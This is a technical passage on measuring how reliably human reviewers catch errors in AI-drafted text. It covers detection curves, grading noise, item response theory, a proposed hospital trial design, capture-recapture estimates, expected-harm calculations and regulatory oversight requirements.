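### How noisy grades flatten the curve

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of severe errors and 40% of mild ones, and a batch has equal numbers of each. If graders put a quarter of each kind in the wrong group, the group labelled severe is three-quarters severe and one-quarter mild. Its catch rate is 70% (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%), and the catch rate of the group labelled mild is 50% (0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80%). The grading errors alone halve the apparent difference, from 40 points to 20.

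The same thing happens to a probit curve. Let s² be the variance of the true log sizes and n² the variance of the grading errors, both normally distributed. The share of the variation in recorded sizes that is real, called the *reliability*, is:

λ = s²/(s² + n²)

The fitted curve then has a larger σ, which means a gentler slope:

σ′ = √(σ² + s²(1 − λ))/λ

An error recorded as large is, on average, slightly smaller than its grade, and errors with the same grade differ in actual size. Both effects make the curve more gradual.

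The next table uses the earlier probit curve, with an a50 of 1 mm and a σ of 0.69. The true log sizes are centred on log a50 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and one grader's errors have the same standard deviation.

| How sizes are graded | Reliability | a90 on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Without error | 1.0 | 2.4 mm |
| Average of four graders | 0.8 | 3.5 mm |
| One grader | 0.5 | 9.8 mm |

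With one grader, the fitted a90 is four times the true value. A larger trial would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong curve. Averaging the grades of several graders helps if they make different mistakes, but four copies of the same AI model might make mostly the same ones.

A flat curve over severity can mean either that severity has little effect on detection or that the severity grades are poor. The modest rise in Fox and colleagues' results may understate the true effect, because their two graders disagreed on 93 of 613 facts. An analyst can have two independent graders grade some of the errors, estimate the noise in the grades from their disagreements, and use that estimate to correct the slope.

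### The charge of circularity

Defining salience by how often reviewers catch each error would guarantee a curve that rises steadily, but the curve wouldn't explain why reviewers catch some errors more often than others. Plotting detection of the airport threat images against their own miss rates would have the same problem. Reviewers would also have to look for a new error before anyone could place it on the salience axis.

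#### Features fixed in advance

One reply is to grade salience from the text alone, before any review starts. Fox and colleagues did this by recording what remained of each removed fact. Their prediction could have failed, and the result is not obvious. The omissions that lost the least information were the hardest to detect. In 55 of 61 such cases, the remaining restatement was under a different heading from the removed text, so finding the gap meant comparing distant parts of the note.

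The evidence that the remaining text itself causes the difference is weaker. In 45 cases, the researchers removed the same fact in two ways, once completely and once leaving a trace, so its importance was the same in both versions. One comparison of how often judges flagged the two versions gave a p-value of 0.022, but it was one of 24 such comparisons, and correcting for that number raised the p-value to 0.54.

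An analyst can also reintroduce circularity by trying many features and keeping whichever fits best. Testing the chosen feature on new errors guards against this. A more lasting limitation is that a feature may apply to only one kind of error. For example, "how much of the fact remains" has no meaning when the error is a wrong date.

#### Ratings from a separate panel

Another approach is to have a separate panel rate how noticeable each error is. This works for any kind of error, and the ratings do not depend on what the reviewers in the trial catch. But the panel has to know where each error is to rate it, and an error can seem obvious once someone has pointed it out. The panel may therefore underestimate how hard subtle errors are to find.

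If the panel members instead search for the errors themselves, their catch rate can serve as the measure. This avoids circularity because one group's results predict another's, but it shows only that both groups find the same errors hard and doesn't explain why. The measure is also noisy. With 20 panel members, the measured catch rate for an error that half of all reviewers would catch has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which flattens the curve in the way described above.

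#### Item response theory

Test designers face a similar problem, since a question is hard if few people answer it correctly, but that depends on who takes the test. Item response theory separates the two by estimating the difficulty of every question and the ability of every person together. Applied to reviewers, its simplest model is:

P(reviewer j catches error i) = F(θⱼ − bᵢ)

Here θ is the reviewer's ability, b is the error's difficulty, and F is the S-shaped logit function from the handbook method. A reviewer with an ability of 1 catches 73% of errors with a difficulty of 0 and 27% of those with a difficulty of 2. The model can compare errors that different reviewers checked, as long as the groups of reviewers or errors overlap.

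The threshold model from the X-ray trial is closely related. There, a crack's difficulty is its threshold minus its depth.

Item response theory does not by itself avoid circularity. It estimates difficulty from hits and misses, so a plot of those same hits and misses against difficulty will rise whatever the errors are like. It also assumes that errors have the same order of difficulty for everyone, which is false if a programmer finds one of two errors easier and a psychologist finds the other easier.

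Its real use is to test features that somebody fixed in advance. An analyst can model each error's difficulty as a sum of feature effects plus a remainder:

bᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × (feature 1) + β₂ × (feature 2) + … + uᵢ

The remainder u is the part of the difficulty that the features do not explain. Suppose difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 and remainders have one of 0.9. The features then explain 64% of the variance (1 − 0.81/2.25), which would be a good result for a measure of salience, but two errors with identical features could still differ widely in difficulty. If the features predict that a reviewer will catch half of such errors, the reviewer would catch 71% of those that are one standard deviation (0.9) easier than predicted and 29% of those that are one standard deviation harder.

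## What data a reviewer curve would need

A study that measures a detection curve for reviewers can take most of its design from the trials already described. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented unless a source is cited beside them. In it, a hospital's AI system drafts one-page letters from patients' records, and clinicians check each letter before it goes out.

### The trial, step by step

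#### Task, tools and time

Reviewers work at their usual desks and in their usual software, with the patient's record open. They get two hours for a batch of 40 letters, an average of three minutes per letter. A time limit on the batch is closer to ordinary work than a limit on each letter, because people spend longer on letters that look odd. The organizers draw ten reviewers at random from everyone who does this job. Ten is the minimum number of inspectors set by NASA's guidance.

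All ten reviewers should get the same instructions. Parker and colleagues describe how the organizers of the Air Force's travelling trial in the 1970s played a recorded briefing with slides at each site so that no group learned more than another. They also recommend a practice set, because reviewers who are still getting used to the format would otherwise improve during the trial.

#### What counts as a hit

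One letter lists a drug dose as 50 mg when the record has 5 mg. One reviewer marks the letter as unsatisfactory without giving a reason, another highlights the dose, and another changes it to 5 mg. All three flag the letter, but only two locate the error and only one corrects it. The trial should record flagging, locating and correcting separately because each gives a different curve.

Flagging is the most generous measure, since a reviewer who never notices the wrong dose may still object to a harmless phrase elsewhere. If reviewers locate 60% of errors and have a 10% chance of objecting to something harmless in any given letter, they will flag about 64% of the faulty letters (60% + 10% × 40%). The main curve should use corrections because they prevent harm, whereas a reviewer who locates the wrong dose can still replace it with another wrong number. A second curve for located errors would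 show whether reviewers fail to notice errors or fail to fix them.

Parker and colleagues warn that teams often regret what they did not record. The software should log which pages of the patient's record each reviewer opened. Those logs would help distinguish a reviewer who never looked at the prescription from one who looked and saw nothing wrong. Reviewers should also rate their confidence in each objection, so that the analyst can draw curves for several criteria.

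#### Severity and salience

Two clinicians grade how much harm each error would do if the letter went out. They work separately, from the finished letters, before any reviewer starts.

Salience has to be measured as a number rather than a grade. Researchers can run a pilot study with other reviewers and other errors to estimate how much weight to give each feature, such as whether the letter contradicts itself or how many pages of the record a reader has to open. They then fix the weights and use them to score the errors in the main trial, so that they don't define salience by the same misses it should explain.

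Severity and salience also have to vary independently. Parker and colleagues note that if the deeper cracks in a set also tend to have a particular shape, nobody can separate the effect of depth from the effect of shape. Three grades of severity and five bands of salience give 15 combinations, and four errors in each make 60 for every type of error. Parker and colleagues likewise suggest 15 flaw sizes with four flaws of each for a hit/miss study. Some combinations will be hard to fill, especially severe errors that almost anyone would notice, because a good AI system may rarely make them.

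#### Errors and clean letters

The trial covers four types of error: wrong values, swapped words such as "left" and "right", invented statements, and omissions. Half are errors the AI system made when drafting letters. The researchers plant the other half, mainly to fill in combinations that the natural errors don't cover.

Using both planted and natural errors, researchers can make a rough check of whether reviewers catch planted errors as often as natural ones of similar salience. With 120 of each, the difference in catch rates could have a 95% margin of error of up to 13 percentage points. Within a single error type, with 30 of each, the margin could reach 25 points.

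No letter has more than one known error, and most have none. Some of these "clean" letters will still contain undiscovered errors, so experts should judge every objection without knowing who made it or whether the letter was supposed to be clean.

All ten reviewers see the same 240 errors, each in a different random order. The analysis doesn't require a shared set of errors, but having one makes it much easier to tell whether a miss reflects a hard error or a weak reviewer.

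#### The model

The analyst fits a curve for each type of error by combining the parts introduced in earlier sections:

Chance that reviewer *j* catches error *i* = U × Φ(α + βxᵢ − bᵢ + θⱼ − cⱼ)

False-call rate of reviewer *j* = Φ(−cⱼ)

Here x is the error's salience score, and α and β set the position and steepness of the curve. There are two random effects: b, the difficulty that the score does not explain, and θ, the reviewer's skill. The reviewer's criterion is c, which can be estimated from the clean letters, and U is the curve's ceiling.

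For example, suppose α + βx is 3.2 for an error, the ceiling is 0.95, and a reviewer of average skill objects to 5% of clean letters, so that c is 1.645. The reviewer has an 89% chance of catching the error if its difficulty is typical for its score (0.95 × Φ(1.555)), and a 68% chance if it is one unit harder.

To estimate the ceiling, the trial has to include errors that nobody should overlook. The top salience band provides 12 of each type.

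#### When to run it again

Even a small change to an inspection system can require a new trial. For penetrant inspection, the Department of Defense calls for a new demonstration when the materials come from a different source, even if their classification is the same, because brands can differ significantly. A new version of an AI model sold under the same product name is a similar change.

The hospital should therefore repeat the full trial when it changes the AI model, the model's instructions, the kind of letter, the software, the checklist or the time allowed. It also needs a regular check for gradual changes in the reviewers. The Department of Defense recommends control charts, which show whether a process has drifted outside its normal range. If reviewers usually object wrongly to 1% of clean letters, experts who audit 2,000 clean letters a month should find about 20 of these false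 calls. Fewer than 7 or more than 33 would be outside the usual limits of three standard deviations. The hospital should then run a short test with fresh planted errors, even if nobody knows of any change.

### What 240 errors cost

If one letter in 20 contains an error, each reviewer has to read 4,800 letters to see 240 errors. At three minutes per letter, that takes 240 hours, or one two-hour batch every working day for almost six months. Ten reviewers would spend 2,400 hours in total.

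Finding the natural errors adds to this. At the same error rate, experts would have to audit at least 2,400 letters to find 120 errors, which would take 600 hours at 15 minutes per letter. They would need more letters if they overlook some errors or if one type is rare.

Few hospitals would pay for this. The table compares it with cheaper arrangements for the same 240 errors.

| Arrangement | Letters per reviewer | Hours per reviewer |
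|---|---|---|
| 5% of letters faulty, everyone sees every error | 4,800 | 240 |
| 25% faulty, everyone sees every error | 960 | 48 |
| 50% faulty, everyone sees every error | 480 | 24 |
| 180 errors at 50% and 60 at 5%, everyone sees every error | 1,560 | 78 |
| 5% faulty, three of the ten reviewers see each error | 1,440 | 72 |
| 5% faulty, one reviewer sees each error | 480 | 24 |

#### Why 29 readings of one error are not 29 errors

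Using fewer errors and having more people read each one is a poor way to save money, because extra readings of one error, like repeated looks at one crack, reveal little about other errors. The Department of Defense compares this to drawing one apple from a barrel. If five inspectors agree that it is red, they know no more about the rest of the barrel than the first inspector did.

Testing many reviewers on the same error can greatly overstate the catch rate. Suppose half of all wrong doses are obvious to every reviewer and the other half are invisible to every reviewer, so the true catch rate is 50%. If a hospital picks one wrong dose at random and shows it to 29 reviewers, there is a 50% chance that all 29 will catch it, which looks like strong evidence of a catch rate above 90%. If the hospital instead picked 29 different wrong doses at random, the chance that reviewers would catch all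 of them would be about one in 537 million.

Real errors are rarely so clear-cut, but each type still needs 60 different errors, no matter how many reviewers read them.

#### Raising the error rate

Putting an error in half of the letters reduces the work from 240 hours to 24. But reviewers may catch more errors when errors are common, so the trial could overstate how well they do in ordinary work. It would also include only 240 clean letters. The handbook's ratio of three sound sites to each flawed one would require 720, which would make the error rate 25%. Parker and colleagues consider that ratio larger than necessary.

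The fourth arrangement in the table measures how rarity affects the catch rate. Each reviewer sees 180 of the errors in batches where half the letters are faulty, and the other 60 in batches where 5% are. Different reviewers get different errors in the rare batches, so each error appears in both conditions and its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Ten reviewers would give 600 readings in the rare condition and 1,800 in the common one. The difference in catch rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points if rarity affected all reviewers alike, and more if it did not.

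The analyst can then correct the whole curve. If reviewers catch 80% of errors in batches where errors are common and 65% where they are rare, the value inside Φ has dropped by 0.46. The same drop would lower a 90% detection rate to 80%. This again assumes that rarity lowers the value inside Φ equally for all errors and does not also lower the curve's ceiling.

#### Dividing the letters among reviewers

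Ten reviewers could split the 4,800 letters, reading 480 each. This would take each reviewer 24 hours and keep errors as rare as they are in ordinary work. But each error would be read only once, so nobody could tell whether a miss came from a hard error or a weak reviewer, and the trial would give little more than an average curve.

If three reviewers read each error and the organizers balance the assignments, every reviewer sees 72 errors and any two reviewers have 16 in common. That overlap is enough to put reviewers and errors on common scales, but each reviewer sees only 18 errors of each type, too few for an individual curve. A hospital could therefore use this design to measure how the group performs, but not to certify particular reviewers.

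#### Planting errors in live work

The hospital could also insert errors into real letters before clinicians check them, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. This adds almost no reading time, and reviewers behave as they normally do, but it is slow. With one planted error in every 100 letters, a reviewer has to check 24,000 letters to see all 240 errors. At 100 letters a day, that takes 240 working days, and the AI model may well change in that time.

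Planting errors raises a more serious ethical problem in a hospital than at an airport. A projected gun disappears once the screener has responded, but a wrong dose stays in the letter until someone removes it. The hospital would have to hold every planted letter after approval and swap in the correct version. Ten reviewers who each miss half of 240 planted errors would approve 1,200 faulty letters. If the swap failed once in a thousand times, about one of those letters would reach a patient. The hospital could avoid this by planting only harmless errors, but then it would not learn how often reviewers catch dangerous ones.

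Secret tests could also damage reviewers' trust, and reviewers who fear for their jobs may protect themselves by objecting to more letters. It would be fairer to tell them beforehand that some letters will contain planted errors, without saying which, and to keep individual scores from their managers. However, reviewers who expect planted errors may look harder than usual or learn to recognize the fakes. A reasonable compromise is to test severe errors only in the separate trial and plant mild ones in live letters to check whether reviewers catch them equally often in both settings.

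### Errors that nobody counted

Researchers who plant errors know where each one is, so they can count the misses. They can't reliably calculate a catch rate for natural errors because they don't know the total. A hospital's logs show the errors reviewers corrected, and complaints reveal a few they missed, but nobody has a list of the rest.

*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate the total. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake: they mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. With errors, two experts read the same letters separately. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second expert found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If 60% is also the second expert's catch rate for errors in general, 24 finds imply a total of 40. As a formula:

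N = n₁ × n₂/m = 30 × 24/18 = 40

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each expert found, and m is the number both found. Together, the experts found 36 different errors, so about four remain undiscovered. With counts this small, the total could plausibly be from 36 to about 45.

That interval allows for chance but not for kinds of error that both experts miss. If the letters also contain 20 omissions that neither expert would ever notice, both lists stay the same and the estimate is still 40, although the true total is 60. A reviewer who caught 20 of the errors would appear to catch 50% of them, when the true rate is 33%.

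The estimate can be too low even if both experts have some chance of finding every error. Suppose there are 30 easy errors and 30 hard ones, and two experts each independently find 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones. Each expert finds 36 errors on average, with about 27 on both lists, so the estimate is 48 errors instead of 60. The overlap is large because both lists consist mostly of easy errors. Errors in text usually differ a lot in difficulty, so the estimated total will tend to be too low and the estimated catch rate too high.

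The estimated total can also be too high if reviewers look for different problems, as a pharmacist and a nurse might, and so find few of the same errors. Objections that are not real errors also raise the estimate, because they usually appear on only one reviewer's list.

Planted errors offer a partial check. If the two experts together find 45 of 60 planted errors, their joint catch rate is 75%, and the 36 natural errors they found suggest a total of 48 rather than 40. This estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones, but a large gap between the two totals would suggest that the experts tend to miss the same errors. Whichever method researchers use, they should list the natural errors without looking at the reviewers' results, since an error listed only because a reviewer caught it can never count as a miss.

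### From the curve to expected harm

A hospital wants the curve mainly to estimate how much harm gets past its reviewers. For N letters, that is:

Expected harm = N × r × Σ sₖ × (1 − PODₖ) × hₖ

Here r is the share of letters with an error, sₖ is the share of those errors at salience level *k*, and hₖ is the average harm from a missed error at that level. The sum runs over all levels.

In the next table, the hospital sends 10,000 letters a month, and 500 of them (5%) contain an error. Harm is the chance that a missed error injures a patient. Where a cell has two numbers, the first uses the best estimate of the catch rate and the second uses its lower 95% confidence bound.

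| Salience | Errors | Catch rate | Missed errors | Harm per missed error | Patients injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 250 | 30%, 20% | 175, 200 | 4% | 7.0, 8.0 |
| Medium | 150 | 70%, 60% | 45, 60 | 2% | 0.9, 1.2 |
| High | 100 | 95%, 88% | 5, 12 | 2% | 0.1, 0.2 |
| All | 500 | | 225, 272 | | 8.0, 9.4 |

The hospital should plan for 9.4 injuries rather than 8.0, for the same reason that engineers use a90/95 rather than a90. (Using all three lower bounds at once is slightly more cautious than it looks, because the three estimates are unlikely all to be too high together.)

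A single catch rate would give a lower answer. Reviewers catch 55% of all errors, and the average error has a 3% chance of injuring someone if they miss it, which gives 6.8 injuries. That calculation ignores that the errors reviewers miss in this example are the more harmful ones. Based on the table, catching every high-salience error would prevent about 0.2 injuries a month, but raising the catch rate for low-salience errors from 20% to 40% would prevent two.

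The confidence bound covers only the catch rates. The error rate and the shares come from audits of natural errors, and these audits tend to miss subtle errors. If the letters really contain 350 low-salience errors instead of 250, the cautious estimate rises from 9.4 to 12.6. Xia and colleagues note that risk models for cracks may need to account for features such as orientation as well as size. Similarly, if reviewers of the letters catch dangerous errors more often than harmless ones of equal salience, each row of the table also needs to be split by severity.

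#### A simulation without a curve

Most people who estimate the value of human review have no such data and must assume a catch rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates review in SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefit costs if their payment error rate is 6% or higher. In the simulation, an AI tool flags possible mistakes in a case before the money goes out, and a reviewer checks each flag.

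The simulation assumes that the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors that the tool flags, and that an ordinary check of one part of a case, without a flag, has a 50% chance of correcting everything wrong there. Chohlas-Wood then varies both figures. Twenty-seven jurisdictions start at or above the 6% threshold, and combining AI flags with statistical risk scores brings 26 of them below it. That number falls to 24 if reviewers correct only 60% of flagged errors and rises to 27 if they correct all of them.

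The assumed success rate of ordinary checks matters more for the cost comparison. Under the main assumptions, review guided by risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as the combined approach in the median jurisdiction where both reach the target. If ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the ratio falls to 2.8. The combined approach is still usually cheaper, so the main conclusion is fairly robust, but the size of the saving depends heavily on a success rate that nobody has measured. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that real performance may differ.

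Varying the 80% also doesn't test the assumption that reviewers are equally likely to correct every flagged error. If there are equal numbers of $100 and $500 errors, reviewers who correct 70% of the small ones and 90% of the large ones correct 80% overall but recover 87% of the money. With those two rates reversed, they still correct 80% of the errors but recover only 73% of the money. The payment error rate is based on dollars, so this difference could decide whether a state has to pay.

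Benefit review would be a good place to measure a curve. A payment error has a size in dollars, and state auditors already work out the correct payment for a random sample of cases by re-examining the files and interviewing the households again. Researchers would have to measure flagged and unflagged review separately. Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors, so reviewers checking flags would find an error most of the time, while reviewers searching unflagged cases would find one much less often. The curve might also be fairly flat, because the dollar size of an error measures its harm rather than how easy it is to notice.

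### What regulation requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* explains that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Once the Act's rules for these systems apply, companies will have to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limitations, watch for their own tendency to trust the output too much, and override or stop the system.

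These duties concern what overseers know and can do. The article sets no minimum catch rate and does not require companies to test how many faulty outputs their overseers notice. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check catches fewer errors if both people tend to accept the same false matches.

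The article does call for *effective* oversight, though, and a company that had never measured its overseers would have little evidence to offer if a regulator asked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes judging effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The risk sum can be used to estimate this reduction. In the hospital example, the 500 errors would injure 15 patients a month without review and an estimated 8.0 to 9.4 with it, so the reviewers prevent 37% to 47% of the harm.

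Other safety rules already require detection to be measured. NASA's standard for spaceflight hardware requires a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence at the flaw size engineers assume, although Parker and colleagues point out that it sets no limit on false calls. European rules require screeners at many airports to retrain if they find too few of the fake threats projected into their X-ray images. A similar rule for AI oversight would have to specify the test errors as well as the pass mark, because a company that chose its own could easily reach 90% by planting obvious ones.
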